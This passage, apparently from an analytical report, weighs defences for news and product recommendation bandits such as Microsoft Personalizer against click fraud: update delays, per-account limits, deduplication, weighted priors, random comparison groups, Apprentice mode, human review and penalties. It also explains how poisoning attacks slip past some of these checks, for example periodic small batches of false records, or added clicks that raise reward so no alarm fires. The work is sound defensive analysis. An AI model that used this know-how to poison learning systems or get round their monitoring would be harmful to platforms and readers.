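Delayed updates leave time to filter out false clicks before the model learns from them. According to Microsoft's *Configure Personalizer learning loop*, customers could retrain every minute, every 15 minutes or every hour. It considered an hour suitable for most uses, and suggested 15 minutes for live news, viral content and live product bidding. False clicks can have the most effect in a short time in those three uses, but delays also do the most harm there. An article on Yahoo's front page lasted six to eight hours, so an hour's delay used up at least an eighth of its life. A full day would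 be much too long for MSN, where a day-old policy got 73% of the clicks of a fresh one.

Personalizer's customers could also choose how long to wait for a reward. Changing that setting made the service reset its model and retrain it on up to two days of recent data. If a customer changed it during an attack without first clearing the data, the new model would learn from the same false records as the old one.

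Limits per account make it more expensive to supply many false results. If a site counts at most 20 visits a day from each account, the 2,000 false visits in the example above require 100 accounts. Such limits don't prevent fraud, since Smith ran up to 10,000 accounts. They also have to cover both long periods and sudden bursts, because Zeng and colleagues designed an attack on bandits without context that needs only small, periodic batches of false records.

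Another Google page lists internet addresses, timing and duplicate interactions among the signals that Google examines. A strict limit per address would discard clicks from honest readers, because a university or mobile network may put hundreds or thousands of devices behind one address. Duplicates are easier to handle. Personalizer could add up the rewards it received for one choice or keep only the earliest. Adding them up would turn ten copies of a click message worth 1 into a reward of 10. Keeping only the earliest would give a reward of 1, but the system would also ignore a purchase that followed the click.

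Account limits don't prevent the single click that kept article B in place. The remedy is to give less weight to a new article's own record, as Roblox does when it combines a new creative's results with those of its campaign. Suppose similar articles have a click rate of 3%, and the system counts that figure as if it came from 200 showings. If B has had four showings without a click, a false click on the fifth raises its estimate from 2.9% to 3.4%, instead of from zero to 20%. The drawback is that the system takes longer to identify good articles. After 200 showings, an article with a true rate of 6% would have an estimate of only 4.5%.

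A fixed comparison group helps an operator tell a manipulated ranking from a change in taste. Yahoo already had one in its random bucket, where Li and colleagues could see the clicks on every article in the pool, including those the main page had dropped. Judging by LinUCB's results in Yahoo's replay, visits given random articles would produce about 44% fewer clicks. If the group received 1% of traffic, the whole site would lose about 0.4% of its clicks.

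Such a group produces useful estimates quickly for the site as a whole. At 1,000 visits a second, each of 30 articles gets about 1,200 showings an hour in a 1% group, which is enough to distinguish a click rate of 3% from one of 5%. For a segment containing 1% of readers, each article gets only 12 showings an hour, too few to be useful within its lifetime. Bots will also visit the comparison group unless the operator limits it to people it has good reason to trust, such as holders of long-standing accounts. Those people's tastes may differ from those of other readers.

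Personalizer offered a more drastic fallback called Apprentice mode. According to Microsoft, the service always returned the customer's default choice in this mode while its model learned by observing. The customer meanwhile gave up any improvement over the default. Microsoft said the model could match the default choices but never do better, and advised customers to expect a match of 60% to 80%. Microsoft also suggested switching to Apprentice mode temporarily when rewards dipped. That would help against a faulty model or an attacker who erases clicks, but an attacker who adds false clicks raises the recorded reward, so no dip would prompt the switch.

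Human review can catch what an automatic comparison misses, but it is slow. A Google specialist usually needs several business days to investigate suspicious clicks, and advertisers can ask only about clicks from the past 60 days. Google also won't confirm which clicks it judged invalid, because that would help fraudsters improve their methods. News editors can act faster, but they cannot inspect every group of readers. At MSN, they could lock a story into place. With 100 groups and 30 articles, there are 3,000 click rates to watch. Even with no attack under way, an alarm with a 5% false-positive rate would go off for about 150 of them at every check.

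Taking away the profit is the one safeguard that doesn't have to slow learning. Google suspends accounts and may withhold payments from publishers, and Spotify charges record labels for artificial streams. These penalties work on people who expect the platform to pay them, but a political campaign that wants certain readers to see a story has no such payments to lose.
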